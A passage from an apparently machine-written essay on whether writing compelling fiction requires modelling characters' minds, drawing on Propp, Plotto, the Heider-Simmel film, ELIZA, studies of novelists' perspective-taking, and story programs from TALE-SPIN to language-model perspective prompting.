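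They may be right about what makes writing valuable, but no test on stories could show it. The claim also doesn't conflict with premise 2 if "compelling" means gripping to readers. Chiang compares machine text to the spots on a butterfly's wings that birds mistake for a predator's eyes. The spots work without a predator, and by the same reasoning a story could work with nobody behind it. *Nächster Vorfall* (Zessnik, 2026), an article in the German newspaper *taz*, reports that an AI-generated work won this year's Caine Prize for African Writing. If so, a lack of human intention did not stop the judges from choosing it.

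## The view that conventions are enough and readers supply the minds

People who reject premise 1 attribute a story's effect to readers, who supply the minds, and to standard parts such as familiar plots and motives, which a writer can combine without considering what anyone believes. If they are right, a machine could write a gripping story without understanding anyone.

### Fairy tales with interchangeable motives

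The idea of standard parts owes a lot to Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist of the 1920s. In *Morphology of the Folktale*, he compared a hundred Russian fairy tales and noticed how often different characters do the same thing. In one tale, a tsar gives the hero an eagle, which carries him to another kingdom. In others, an old man gives him a horse or a sorcerer gives him a little boat, with the same result. Propp called such an act a function and defined it by its significance for the course of the action. A father's gift of a hundred rubles, which the hero spends on a wise cat, is therefore a different function from a gift of money that rewards the hero's bravery at the end.

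Propp described all the tales with only 31 functions. A tale can leave some of them out, but the rest always come in the same order. For example, someone leaves home, the hero breaks a rule, a villain asks for information and gets it, and soon afterwards the villain does harm that the hero has to put right.

Motives hardly matter in Propp's scheme. A hero may go on a quest because his father is ill or because his wicked sister wants to get rid of him, and the search has the same structure either way. A villain may drive someone from home out of envy, hatred or fear of competition, and the story continues whatever the motive. Propp concluded that characters' feelings and intentions never affect the course of the action.

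He was describing oral fairy tales, which have much simpler characters than most novels. Finding a pattern in finished tales doesn't show how the storytellers produced them. But others have turned such patterns into instructions.

### Story grammars and *Plotto*

A story grammar, like the one in BRUTUS, divides a story into parts much as ordinary grammar divides a sentence. A story might consist of a setting and an episode, and the episode might consist of a problem, an attempt to solve it and an outcome. Botelho (2021), in *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation*, describes programs that generate stories from such grammars or from fixed sequences of mandatory and optional events. In the 1960s, the linguist Joseph Grimes wrote what may have been the first story program, to help him study the structure of Huichol, an unwritten language of Mexico.

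Human writers have used similar methods. *Plotto* (Cook, 1928) offered them a catalogue of situations, which Cook called conflicts because each sets a purpose against an obstacle. The website of a digital edition counts 1,462 of them. Letters stand for the characters, so A is the hero, B the heroine, F-B her father and A-3 a rival or enemy of the hero. Numbers before and after each conflict refer to other conflicts that could lead up to it or follow from it.

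Cook shows how to chain four of these conflicts into the plot of "Transients in Arcadia", an O. Henry story in which two poor people each pretend to be rich. But O. Henry had died long before *Plotto* came out, so Cook was reconstructing a plot he already knew, which is much easier than finding a good one among all the possible combinations.

### A revenge plot built from rules

Propp's functions, Cook's conflicts and a definition of revenge are enough to produce a short plot. Tobias's *20 Master Plots Excerpt* defines the revenge plot as the hero's retaliation for a real or imagined injury, almost always outside the law. In this example, the hero is Tom, a miller who loves Ellen, and the villain is her uncle Ralph.

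| Rule | Event |
| --- | --- |
| The hero quarrels with the heroine's father (Cook, conflict 43) | Tom quarrels with Ellen's father |
| The villain asks about his victim and gets an answer (Propp) | Ralph asks a servant when the old man walks home, and she tells him |
| The villain does harm, with a motive from a list (Propp) | Ralph kills the old man over an inheritance |
| The innocent hero is arrested for the killing (Cook, conflict 43) | A constable arrests Tom |
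| The hero learns of the crime (Propp) | The servant tells Tom what Ralph asked her |
| The hero retaliates outside the law (Tobias) | Tom escapes from jail and burns down Ralph's house |

A writer can apply these rules without considering what Ralph or Tom believes. The writer could choose the motive by rolling a die, and getting envy would change only the third row. Two of the rules are about people finding things out, but even these don't require the writer to track who knows what, because the order of the rows determines it.

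Readers will probably see more in the plot than the rules put there. They may assume that Ralph is glad to let Tom take the blame, or that the servant speaks up because she feels guilty, though neither feeling is in the table. The plot is only an outline and isn't compelling yet, but readers already see its characters as people.

### Triangles with motives

The best-known evidence that people see minds so readily comes from Heider and Simmel's (1944) film of moving shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, they filmed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moving around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. They showed the film, which lasted about two and a half minutes, twice to each of three groups of women students.

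They asked the 34 students in the first group simply to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining student wrote about triangles and rectangles, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

Heider and Simmel told the 36 students in the second group to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each shape was. Nearly everyone described the large triangle as aggressive or bad-tempered. Half of the students thought two men were fighting over a woman.

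Viewers interpreted a movement in light of what came before and after it. When one shape moves behind another, it could be chasing or following. Heider and Simmel compare this to seeing two animals run through long grass. A dog behind a rabbit seems to be chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one seems to be following. The large triangle had already won a fight, so when it went round the house behind the other two, viewers saw a chase.

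Heider had characters in mind when he made the film, which weakens it as evidence against premise 1. In *Our storytelling nature*, Gottschall (2021) quotes Heider's autobiography, where Heider recalls planning the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends and the large triangle as a bully. Most viewers saw roughly what he had planned.

The third group watched the film backwards, so they saw a sequence of events that nobody had planned. Again the experimenters told them to treat the shapes as people, and 42 of the 44 did, but their stories varied much more. In one, Man tries to save Woman from Evil and ends up resigned to Fate. In another, a husband and wife argue over their child. So people find minds in shapes that move by themselves, but they agree much more about what those minds want when someone has arranged the movements to show it. A writer usually needs such agreement. *Othello*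 would fail as a tragedy if half the audience thought Iago meant well.

### The ELIZA effect

People also see minds in computer programs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and turned part of it into a reply. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, ELIZA swapped the pronouns and replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here." If it found no keyword, it could use a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or return to something the user had mentioned earlier.

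Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because of what it writes is now called the ELIZA effect.

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the reply is "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that they have never heard of boats. The user invents this reason, just as a reader invents the servant's guilt.

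Readers can supply the minds most easily when a text makes few specific claims. A novel makes thousands, about who was where, what they heard and what they did next. If a character reacts in chapter twelve to a conversation he never heard, readers are likely to blame the author. They forgive gaps much more readily than contradictions, and a long plot gives a writer many chances to contradict earlier events.

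### How *Othello* helps its audience

Besides repetition, short episodes and the play's two timescales, van Duijn and co-authors identify three devices that help audiences follow *Othello*: characterisation, shifts of viewpoint and familiar frames. A frame is a bundle of background knowledge that a few words can call up. Anyone who recognises a story about adultery already knows that two people are married, that one of them loves somebody else, and that the lovers don't want the other spouse to find out. That last part is third-order, because the lovers want the spouse not to know that they love each other. A writer who chooses an adultery plot gets all of this ready-made.

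Supporters of this view can therefore say that the conventions contain the nesting, so neither writer nor reader has to work it out afresh. The study, which is about audiences, only partly supports this. It suggests that these devices make the play easier to follow, but that audiences still understand the characters mainly with the skills they use on real people. Its evidence is a close reading of one play. It proposes testing the idea by rewriting passages with one device changed at a time and measuring how well readers keep up.

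Even in *Othello*, the frame leaves a lot for the writer to do. Knowing that jealous husbands suspect their wives doesn't help anyone write Iago's speech after the brawl that costs Cassio his post. When Othello asks what happened, Iago says he would rather have his tongue cut out than harm Cassio, and then gives an account that is accurate but makes Cassio look as guilty as possible. The speech has to convince Othello that Iago is loyal while letting the audience, who know that Iago set up the brawl, see his treachery.

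### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues have made a similar case about language models. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, but has never seen anything they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the other islander faces an angry bear with only a few sticks and asks for help, it has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what people intend to communicate by them, and argue that a system trained only on the words cannot learn it.

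A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because they combine pieces of language according to how often they go together, without reference to meaning. In their view, the text seems coherent because readers can't help looking for an intention behind it. This is the ELIZA effect on a much larger scale.

Current models give detailed advice about bears and sticks. Defenders of the octopus argument can reply that the internet is full of such advice, so a model needs only the words. In a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender still describes chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text. Defenders can also reply that the octopus learned only from messages, while many newer models also learn from images, people's ratings of their answers and running computer code. Bender and Koller had allowed that training on more than words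 might teach a system some meaning. This reply protects the argument but makes it apply to fewer of the models people now use.

Not everyone agrees that models learn so little from words alone. Van Dijk cites Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argue that models store a great deal of knowledge about the world in the relations between their internal representations. But van Dijk also cites researchers who think models lack the human experience needed to work out what the characters in a story are thinking. The octopus example can't settle this disagreement, because Bender and Koller made up the octopus's failure with the bear.

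### Borrowed understanding

Conventions contain more information about minds than the revenge plot suggests. Cook wrote that his conflicts came from "the vast storehouse of Human Nature", and false beliefs are common in them. In one, two people each think the other is a criminal and fall in love anyway. In the pair of conflicts behind the O. Henry plot, neither pretender knows that the other is pretending. Cook also considers the reader's mind, adding that a writer who hides both pretences until the end will give the reader a double surprise.

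Propp also found that characters often have to learn something before they can act. They overhear a conversation, or a captured princess sends her parents a letter by a little dog. In one tale a witch means to eat Ivan but eats her own daughter by mistake. She doesn't realise this until Ivan, laughing in his hiding place, tells her. The chase that follows depends on her false belief and its correction. Propp counts most such moments as links between functions rather than as functions, which is partly why his scheme seems to have so little to do with minds.

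A storyteller who repeats the tale doesn't have to work out what the witch believes, because earlier storytellers already did, just as someone baking from a recipe relies on other people's knowledge of yeast. This counts against premise 1, at least for stories that stay close to familiar patterns. It also makes it harder to say that a language model has learned *only* conventions, because a model trained on millions of such stories might well have learned something about the minds behind them.

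Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, doubted that models could easily learn to reason about minds from stories, because stories mostly leave that reasoning unstated. In their variant of the Sally and Anne test, Bob moves Alice's celery from a basket to a box while she is away, and the question is where Bob thinks she will look. ChatGPT wrongly answered "the box", although it must have read many stories about people who don't know what happened while they were away. It gave that answer in May 2023, and developers have since replaced the model, so the mistake shows only that a system can read a great many stories without reliably learning the reasoning behind them.

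Rules work least well when a plot needs a new reason for an act. Propp noticed that most of what characters do in the middle of a tale follows from what has already happened, but that villainy needs an extra motive. Suppose the revenge plot now requires Ralph, the murderer, to give evidence in Tom's favour. Hatred, envy and greed would all give Ralph reason to let Tom hang. Remorse would explain the evidence, but it would make Ralph much less of a villain.

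A better reason might be that the dead man's will leaves the farm to Ralph only if Ellen marries. Ralph knows she will marry nobody but Tom, so he needs Tom out of jail. To invent this reason, the author has to combine what Ralph wants with what he believes about Ellen. Programmers tried to supply such reasons with TALE-SPIN, a story program of the 1970s, and later narrative planners, which worked from characters' goals.

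Supporters of the view can answer that a language model has learned far more conventions than *Plotto* contains, perhaps including one about a murderer who needs his scapegoat set free. That may be true, but the model could not rely on that convention if the terms of the will were reversed. If Ellen had to stay single for Ralph to inherit, he should want Tom to hang, and a writer who still had him testify for Tom would have copied the twist without the motive behind it.

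## Whether human novelists are better at reading minds

If writing fiction depends mainly on modelling minds, novelists should be better at it than other people, and the best novelists should be better at it than the rest. In *Do Fiction Writers Have Superior Perspective Taking Ability?* (2014), Theanna Bischoff and Joan Peskin tested both predictions and found no support for either.

The researchers first surveyed the public, who rated fiction writers as better than average at working out what others think and feel. They then tested 60 people in three groups of twenty, which Oatley describes on OnFiction, a blog about the psychology of fiction. The established writers had each published a book of fiction with an independent publishing house. The intermediate writers were taking a fiction course, had published in a magazine or had self-published. The third group did not write fiction.

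Everyone took three tests. In the first, they looked at 36 photographs showing only people's eyes and chose one of four adjectives to describe what each person was thinking or feeling. In the second, they watched 15 video clips of people interacting and answered a question about what was happening in each. In the third, they read two short stories and marked statements about the characters' nested mental states as true or false. They also supplied a short story of their own, which three experts scored for quality.

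The groups did not differ significantly on any of the tests, and people who wrote better stories did not get better scores. Bischoff and Peskin also measured age, verbal intelligence, depressive symptoms and how much fiction people read, in case one of these obscured a difference between the groups.

Bischoff (2013) reports in *Interior Music*, a thesis with the same design, that story quality did correlate with one related measure, cognitive complexity. Psychologists usually measure this by asking people to describe someone they know and counting the distinct qualities they mention. A person who calls a friend generous with money but stingy with praise scores higher than one who just calls the friend nice. Seeing people as many-sided may well help a novelist, but describing a friend is a form of character writing, so the measure may partly reflect skill at description.

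With 20 people per group, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average novelist outscores about four in five non-writers. A gap half as wide would be missed about seven times in ten. The lack of a link between test scores and story quality is more informative because it is based on all 60 people, which would probably be enough to detect even a moderate link. The results therefore count against the idea that good novelists are exceptional mind-readers, but they don't rule out a modest advantage.

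Bischoff and Peskin suggest that skill at taking other people's perspectives depends heavily on context. Oatley thinks they may be right. He adds that readers of fiction meet a wide range of people and circumstances, while writers tend to dwell on negative emotions, which he assumes are their own. He bases this on a 2006 study in which he and two colleagues compared the language of writers and physicists. He thinks writers project themselves into their fiction, which may require no more perspective-taking than everyday life.

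On this account, a writer's model of a character is largely a model of the writer, and Shakespeare could have written Othello's jealousy by remembering his own. But Iago and Desdemona would react very differently to the same news, so even a writer who builds both from personal feelings must also know how people differ.

### Characters with minds of their own

Many novelists describe a sense that a character thinks, speaks or acts independently of them, which sounds like the opposite of projection. Philip Pullman said he had to negotiate with the proud Mrs Coulter before she would spend time in a cave in *The Amber Spyglass*. Sara Paretsky's detective "refused" to go to prison until Paretsky promised her true love. *The Illusion of Independent Agency* (Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi, 2003) uses its title phrase for this experience.

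They interviewed 50 people who had been writing fiction for at least five years, 17 of them published. All but four (92%) described at least some experience of the illusion, though for 22 of them it was slight. Some of the interview questions were also leading, such as whether the character ever seemed to be writing the story while the author simply listened. In a separate survey that didn't mention the illusion, users of a website described how they bring characters to life. About a quarter of their 328 strategies involved watching characters or talking to them.

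The illusion was somewhat stronger in the published writers, who averaged 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.32 for the rest. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Foxwell, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2020), in *‘I’ve learned I need to treat my characters like people’*, surveyed a more successful group, 181 writers attending the Edinburgh International Book Festival. 63% said they heard their characters' voices, and 61% said their characters acted of their own accord at least sometimes. Only 13% described characters who were always independent. For about a quarter, the independence appeared only once the story had reached a certain point. These figures may be too high for writers in general, because only 12% of the festival's guests took part and the invitation mentioned characters' voices, which gave writers who never hear any little reason to reply.

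Taylor and colleagues compare the illusion to driving, which takes conscious effort at first and later becomes automatic. Foxwell and colleagues think the skill that becomes automatic is predicting how a particular character will respond, just as it does with a friend. One of their respondents wrote of reaching a point where "I know them like you'd know a real person you'd met". This is good evidence that many novelists use models of their characters, and use them without deliberate reasoning.

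A writer's feeling that characters act independently shows only that the writer is unaware of making something up. It is not evidence that the writer's models of other minds are accurate, and it is compatible with Oatley's idea that the material comes from the writer's own life. Enid Blyton wrote that a character would sometimes make a joke so funny that she could not have thought of it herself in a hundred years, although she had thought of it. In the Edinburgh survey, 30% of writers said that their characters' voices were not fully distinct from their own inner speech.

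Novelists also get no correction when they predict what a character will do. Pullman can't be wrong about Mrs Coulter in the way he could be wrong about a neighbour, because she isn't real and can't contradict him. A novelist could therefore spend decades writing vivid, argumentative characters and still be only average at reading strangers.

The writers in Taylor and colleagues' study rated themselves well above the general population on perspective-taking. But the questionnaire covered habits, such as whether respondents try to look at everybody's side of a disagreement before deciding, and people who try harder don't necessarily succeed more often. People are also poor judges of their own skill. Bischoff and Peskin cite a 2004 paper by Ames and Kammrath whose subtitle gives its finding: "Narcissism, not actual competence, predicts self-estimated ability".

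Empathy may draw people to writing without making them better at it. A later post on OnFiction (2018) reports that people drawn to writing fiction tend to be higher in empathy, more open to intellectual and aesthetic challenges, and more given to fantasy. The post summarises a study by Marta Maslej, Oatley and Mar, which also looked at who could create interesting characters. In the supplement to *Creating Fictional Characters* (Maslej, 2017), this ability was associated with writing fiction and poetry, reading poetry, and openness, none of which measures how well someone understands other people.

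### Minds in children's stories

Since nearly all adults pass the Sally and Anne test, a link between theory of mind and storytelling might be easier to see in children, who are still developing both. In a study at Leiden University, van Dijk analysed 442 stories told by 442 children aged 4 to 12. Each story was labelled by how developed its characters' minds were. Characters who only perceive and react ranked lower, and characters with explicit thoughts and wishes ranked highest. The study then tested whether a program could predict the label from features of the story's language.

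Stories whose characters had richer minds also had more complex language. In an earlier sample of 51 stories, a richer vocabulary predicted richer characters in both younger and older children, but more complex grammar did not. Van Dijk suggests that a larger vocabulary helps a child organise and represent what characters think and feel.

The link is partly built into the method, because a story could earn the top label by saying what characters think or want, and verbs such as "think" and "want" were also among the language features. Van Dijk argues that this problem is not serious. The labels also missed mental states that a child only implied. If a character "is seen" doing something wrong, the child has understood that the character wanted to keep it secret and that someone else has found out, but this counts only as perception.

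More importantly for premise 1, the study measured how the children portrayed their characters' minds but did not compare this with the children's scores on theory-of-mind tests. A child who gives a dragon complicated feelings may understand people unusually well, or may just know more words for feelings.

### What reading and writing do for the mind

A larger body of research tests whether reading fiction improves theory of mind. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano published five experiments, reproduced in *A point to reading*, in which people who had just read literary fiction did better on theory-of-mind tests than people who had read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Several careful attempts to repeat the result failed. A 2018 meta-analysis of 14 experiments put the average benefit at only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, while Castano (2025), in *Fiction and Social Cognition*,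 defends the effect and disputes the failed replications. Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, ran a longer trial, randomly assigning young adults to read fiction, read nonfiction or give up reading for pleasure. The two reading groups were asked to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Among the 210 people with complete results, those who read fiction did no better than either of the other groups on theory of mind, empathy or social functioning. Even a large benefit would not settle premise 1, that people need theory of mind to write fiction, because these experiments only test the effects of reading it.

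Writing about people may itself bring social benefits. Dodell-Feder and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Black and Barnes that found such benefits whether or not the writing was fiction. If the benefits lasted and added up, published novelists should have done better on Bischoff and Peskin's tests than people who write nothing.

### Needing an ability without needing more of it

Fiction writers may all need an ordinary level of theory of mind, with differences in quality coming from something else, such as an ear for dialogue or a willingness to revise. Similarly, a portrait painter has to be able to see the sitter, but among painters with normal eyesight, those with the sharpest vision don't necessarily paint the best portraits. Bischoff and Peskin's results fit this explanation well, since presumably all 60 of their participants had ordinary theory of mind.

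So premise 1 could still be true despite the null result, but it would be less useful for judging machines. If any mind-reading ability above a modest threshold is enough for writing fiction, a brilliant story is no better evidence of that ability than a competent one, and a model whose stories improve between versions has not necessarily become better at understanding people.

Testing for a threshold would require people who fall below it. Carney, Wlodarski and Dunbar (2014), in *Inference or Enaction?*, note that researchers who think theory of mind comes first often cite the difficulties that some autistic people have in understanding and producing narratives. Their opponents argue that people learn to understand each other partly through stories, so difficulty with stories makes it harder to understand people. Several published novelists are autistic, but they are not clear exceptions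 to premise 1 because many autistic adults pass false-belief tests.

Carney and colleagues also tested whether stories improve when they contain more nested mental states, as one might expect if good writers are those who can manage more orders of intentionality. They gave 96 people, nearly all students, short stories about either relationships or spies. In the relationship plot, an unhappy wife and her lover arrange for an escort to seduce her husband, so that she can divorce him without guilt. A more intricate version adds that the husband is secretly gay and has paid the lover to seduce *her*. The extra layers raised the average rating of literary quality for the relationship stories from 4.25 to 4.58 out of 7, but lowered it for the spy stories from 3.93 to 3.34. Each genre had only one basic plot, so the difference may have more to do with the plots than the genres. Still, the spy ratings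 suggest that a good writer also needs to judge when extra mental states would make a story worse.

Alternatively, novelists may have an unusual ability that the tests missed. In the photograph test, people start with a look and name the feeling behind it, whereas a novelist starts with the feeling and has to invent a look, a remark or a silence that conveys it, and may spend a week getting it right. Tests of this general kind seem to better suit actors, who, unlike novelists, work with faces and voices. Bischoff and Peskin cite a 2009 study by Goldstein and colleagues entitled *Actors Are Skilled in Theory of Mind but Not Empathy*.

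This defence of premise 1 weakens premise 3. If novelists have a special skill that doesn't help them read a stranger's eyes or interpret a conversation on video, then understanding characters well doesn't guarantee understanding real people well, even for humans.

None of the three tests measured how well writers predict their readers' reactions, and writers may have an advantage there. Researchers could ask published novelists and non-writers to read an unfamiliar mystery, stopping every few pages to predict whom most readers will suspect, and then compare the predictions with readers' answers. If the novelists did no better on this task either, it would be much harder to argue that they have an advantage the earlier tests missed.

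## Whether giving a program its characters' perspectives improves its stories

Since the 1970s, programmers have been adding character models to story-writing programs and seeing how the stories change. This is close to the reverse of an experiment that nobody can run on novelists, which would be taking away their theory of mind to see whether their novels get worse.

### TALE-SPIN and its failed tales

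James Meehan wrote TALE-SPIN at Yale in 1975 and 1976. An earlier program, the Automatic Novel Writer, picked a murderer and a victim at random from two lists and put their names into ready-made text, according to Ryan, in *Story generation then and now*. TALE-SPIN instead simulated a small world of talking animals:

1. It created characters, places and objects, along with natural laws. For example, a crow that opens its beak to sing drops whatever it is holding.
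2. It gave one character a goal, such as satisfying hunger.
3. It planned backwards from the goal. To eat honey, Joe Bear must have some, so he must go to where it is, so he must find out where that is.
4. It carried out the plan and updated the facts and the characters' beliefs as it went.

The story was a record of what happened. The program stored each character's beliefs separately from the facts, so Joe Bear might walk to a tree that he wrongly believed had honey in it, just as Sally goes to the basket in the false-belief task. He could also be wrong about others' feelings, and ask a bird for help because he mistakenly thought it liked him.

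These character models were explicit and detailed, but the stories that worked as intended were often dull. In one, John Bear is hungry, walks to some blueberries, eats them and is less hungry. Ryan thinks a plot is more interesting when readers have to compare what happens with something that doesn't happen, such as a plan that fails or a promise that a liar never means to keep. TALE-SPIN could produce such plots, but it had no way to select them over simpler ones like John Bear's.

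Its failures were more entertaining. In recollections published in Wardrip-Fruin's *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (2006), Meehan describes putting up the "mis-spun tales" in the corridors to amuse people. *Off the Beaten Plot*, by Montfort and Kusnick, quotes one in which an ant slips and falls into a river and the next sentence is "Gravity drowned", which happened because Meehan had programmed gravity as a character.

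Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.5*, describes another tale that went wrong in a subtler way. Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find honey. George has nothing to gain by answering, so the program asks the user how kind George is. The user replies "somewhat", and George decides to answer out of kindness. But the procedure that handles his answer receives no record of this motive. It asks the user whether George feels deceptive towards Arthur, and the user says "a lot". George therefore lies to Arthur out of kindness. The program contained no kind reason for the lie, though a reader might decide that George thinks Arthur should lose weight.

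The characters could also spoil a story by behaving sensibly. Meehan wanted the program to tell Aesop's fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing, so that it drops its cheese. But he had included a rule that characters who have food eat it, so the crow ate the cheese and the fox had no reason to flatter it. He solved this by making the crow not hungry. Although the crow had no reason of its own to lack an appetite, Meehan, as the author, needed the cheese to last until the fox arrived.

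In a comment on Meehan's recollections, a reader who teaches interactive narrative said that characters who each pursue private goals rarely produce a story, so later programs also modelled what an author wants. He shared a story from a reimplementation of TALE-SPIN. Police come to a house looking for drugs and beat up everyone in the family, though none of them knows where the drugs are. The program's rule for getting information by force did not require the police to believe that the victim had any. Adding that condition would have made the police less absurd, but it would not have given the story a point.

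### Giving every act a reason

Other programs start from the ending the author wants. This ending is the goal for a planner, which takes a description of the world and a list of possible actions and searches for a series of actions that leads to the goal. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards.

*Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) describes a story about a king, a knight and a princess, which the author wants to end with the king dead and the princess locked in a tower. An ordinary planner might have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in. Both actions are possible and the ending is correct, but she has no reason to do either. The planner doesn't distinguish what the author wants from what the characters want, so the characters may all work together to bring about an ending that none of them would choose. Forbidding princesses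 to kill kings would fix this story, but it would also rule out a story in which a princess kills a king in self-defence.

Riedl and Young's own planner, IPOCL, also requires every deliberate act to serve a goal of the character who performs it. Something earlier in the story, or in the starting situation, must give the character that goal. Accidents and involuntary reactions are exempt. If an act still has no reason when the plan is otherwise finished, the planner goes back and tries another plan.

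In their main example, the author wants the President of the United States to become corrupt. The planner works backwards:

1. A bribe would make the President corrupt, so the planner adds one from a villain.
2. The villain needs a reason. One effect of the bribe is that he controls the President, so the planner makes this his goal. The author has already specified that he wants such control, so this goal needs no further explanation.
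3. The villain needs money for the bribe, so the planner has the hero give it to him.
4. The hero needs a reason, so the planner adds an earlier scene in which the villain coerces him into wanting the villain to have the money.
5. The villain needs a reason for the coercion. It gets him the money for the bribe, so it belongs to his plan to control the President.

The finished story runs in the opposite direction. A villain who wants power forces the hero to hand over money and uses it to bribe the President. The President's corruption was the author's goal, and none of the characters shared it.

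TALE-SPIN works out what happens from what a character wants. IPOCL instead begins with the events the plot needs and finds characters who could want them. This is closer to what the revenge plot required, since Ralph, the murderer, needed a reason to testify for the man he had framed. The planner only has to check that a reader could see why the villain acts, without simulating his thoughts, so it is partly a rudimentary model of the reader.

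IPOCL keeps track of what each character wants but not what each believes, so it could not have written *Othello*, in which Othello falsely believes that Desdemona is unfaithful. Its characters also achieve every goal it gives them, so a hero can defeat a villain only after the villain has got what he wanted. Riedl and Young's test story took about twelve hours to generate, even with hints about which goals were reasonable.

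IPOCL and an ordinary planner each produced a story loosely based on Aladdin, which had to end with King Jafar and Jasmine married and the genie dead. In the ordinary planner's version, Aladdin kills the genie for no apparent reason. In IPOCL's version, the genie frightens him first. Thirty-two computer science students each read one of the stories and rated possible answers to questions such as why Aladdin killed the dragon. An existing model of how people understand stories predicted which answers were good.

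On a scale from 1 to 4, IPOCL's readers rated the good answers 3.20 on average, compared with 2.99 for the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They rated the poor answers 1.19, compared with 1.30, a significant difference. So IPOCL's readers may have understood the characters' motives slightly better, but the study didn't measure whether they enjoyed the story more. IPOCL's story was also longer and sometimes stated the motives outright, as in "Aladdin wants the genie to die," but Riedl and Young doubt that either feature explains the result.

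Readers of the ordinary story tended to accept explanations that the text didn't rule out. They supplied motives that the program had omitted, like the people who saw a bully in a cardboard triangle. This makes it harder to measure how much a character model adds.

### Little Red Riding Hood in the first person

Language models allow a simpler test, because a researcher can ask for each character's point of view. Zhang and Davis (2026), in *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing*, did this with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model turned 20 writing prompts into 100 outlines, each with two main characters and three acts, and then wrote two stories from each outline.

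For one story, the model simply expanded the outline. For the other, it first listed traits for both characters at each event and narrated the event in the first person as each of them. The software picked two details at random from each narration, and the model worked them into a third-person story. Zhang and Davis illustrate the idea with Little Red Riding Hood:

| Stage | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
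| Outline | On her way through the forest, Red Riding Hood comes across the Wolf and lets him know where she is headed |
| Red's account | "He seemed kind, so I answered him honestly." She is curious and senses no danger |
| The Wolf's account | "She trusted me quickly, and I noticed it at once." He speaks softly to keep her talking |
| Story that stresses her trust and his opportunism | She thinks he is kind and answers honestly, and he sees at once how easily she trusts him |
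| Story that stresses her curiosity and his manipulation | She senses no danger and goes on talking, while he speaks softly so that she will |

The outline contains no thoughts at all, but both finished versions contrast what Red thinks of the Wolf with what he is doing.

A model trained on expert judgements of writing rated the story with perspectives better in 72 of the 100 pairs. Three experienced writers also compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which story was which. A majority of them judged that the version with perspectives had richer characters in 29 pairs and was better overall in 25. The plain version did not win a majority in any pair. Individual votes were less one-sided, with 73% favouring the version with perspectives overall.

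Those gains are large, but the two versions differed in much more than perspective. If each act counts as one event, the longer procedure gave the model 54 extra traits and up to 1,200 words of first-person narration to draw on. It also included a separate editing step, with instructions to make the story "read *better*". Zhang and Davis did not test these parts separately, so the editing might account for much of the gain.

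The writers' comments suggest that physical detail could also explain the improvement. They praised details such as trembling fingers, itching knees and a character who arrives still wearing a coffee-shop apron. They also said that these stories let them feel a character's emotions instead of just hearing about them. Trembling fingers suggest a state of mind, but the model could have come up with the apron by thinking about the character's job. Notes on clothes and furniture might have improved the stories too. When raters preferred the plain version, they said it was more concise and better paced, and some found the other stories overwritten.

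The procedure did not limit the characters' knowledge either. The model had the full outline each time it narrated an event, including the end of Red's story when it wrote as her. Her remark that she sensed no danger sounds like hindsight, because a girl who suspected nothing would be more likely to mention the Wolf's good manners or the flowers by the path. The procedure therefore tests whether the model can write in a character's voice more than whether it can keep track of what the character doesn't know.

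Zhang and Davis also tried the tool with 12 writers, who felt it gave them more control over their characters than a system that let them chat with them. One beginner said the first-person accounts showed when the model had misunderstood a personality, which could then be corrected. These accounts may be useful to writers even if they do little for the stories the model writes alone.

### One agent for each character

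A program can enforce the limits on what characters know by running each one as a separate agent. In *Othello*, for example, the agent playing Othello would receive only what he sees and hears. It would see Cassio laugh but never receive the speeches in which Iago explains his plan to the audience. It could not reveal that Desdemona is innocent, because its input would not include that fact.

The idea of separate agents is older than language models. Botelho describes systems in which stories emerge from the interactions of independent characters, sometimes with a director that has a view of the whole story. Riedl and Young explain why a director may be necessary. In one such system, I-Storytelling, the outcome depended heavily on where the characters started and what they wanted, and a poor choice of either could produce a story with no conflict. A sensible Othello, for example, might ask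 Cassio about the handkerchief in the third act and avert the tragedy. Language models can now play the characters, but Zhang and Davis describe recent tools of this kind mainly as ways for human writers to explore a character's traits and history.

If separate agents did write better stories, the language model might not be the reason. Something has to decide which events each agent learns about, and if the surrounding software decides, it does what premise 1 requires of a writer. The agent playing Othello doesn't have to separate his beliefs from the facts, because it never receives the facts. A good story from such a system would be evidence that keeping track of who knows what improves fiction, but not that the model can do it.

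A fairer experiment would compare four stories written from each outline, with the same number of words in the notes and the same amount of editing:

| Notes before the story | What the comparison would test |
| --- | --- |
| A general plan of the scenes | How good the story is without special notes on detail or perspective |
| Descriptions of clothes, rooms and weather | Whether any concrete detail helps |
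| First-person accounts by characters who know the whole outline | Whether a character's voice adds anything to detail |
| First-person accounts by characters who know only what they have witnessed | Whether limited knowledge adds anything to voice |

The outlines would need to include secrets and misunderstandings, because the last two kinds of notes would be almost the same in a story where every character knows everything.

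### Whether the model already had the perspective

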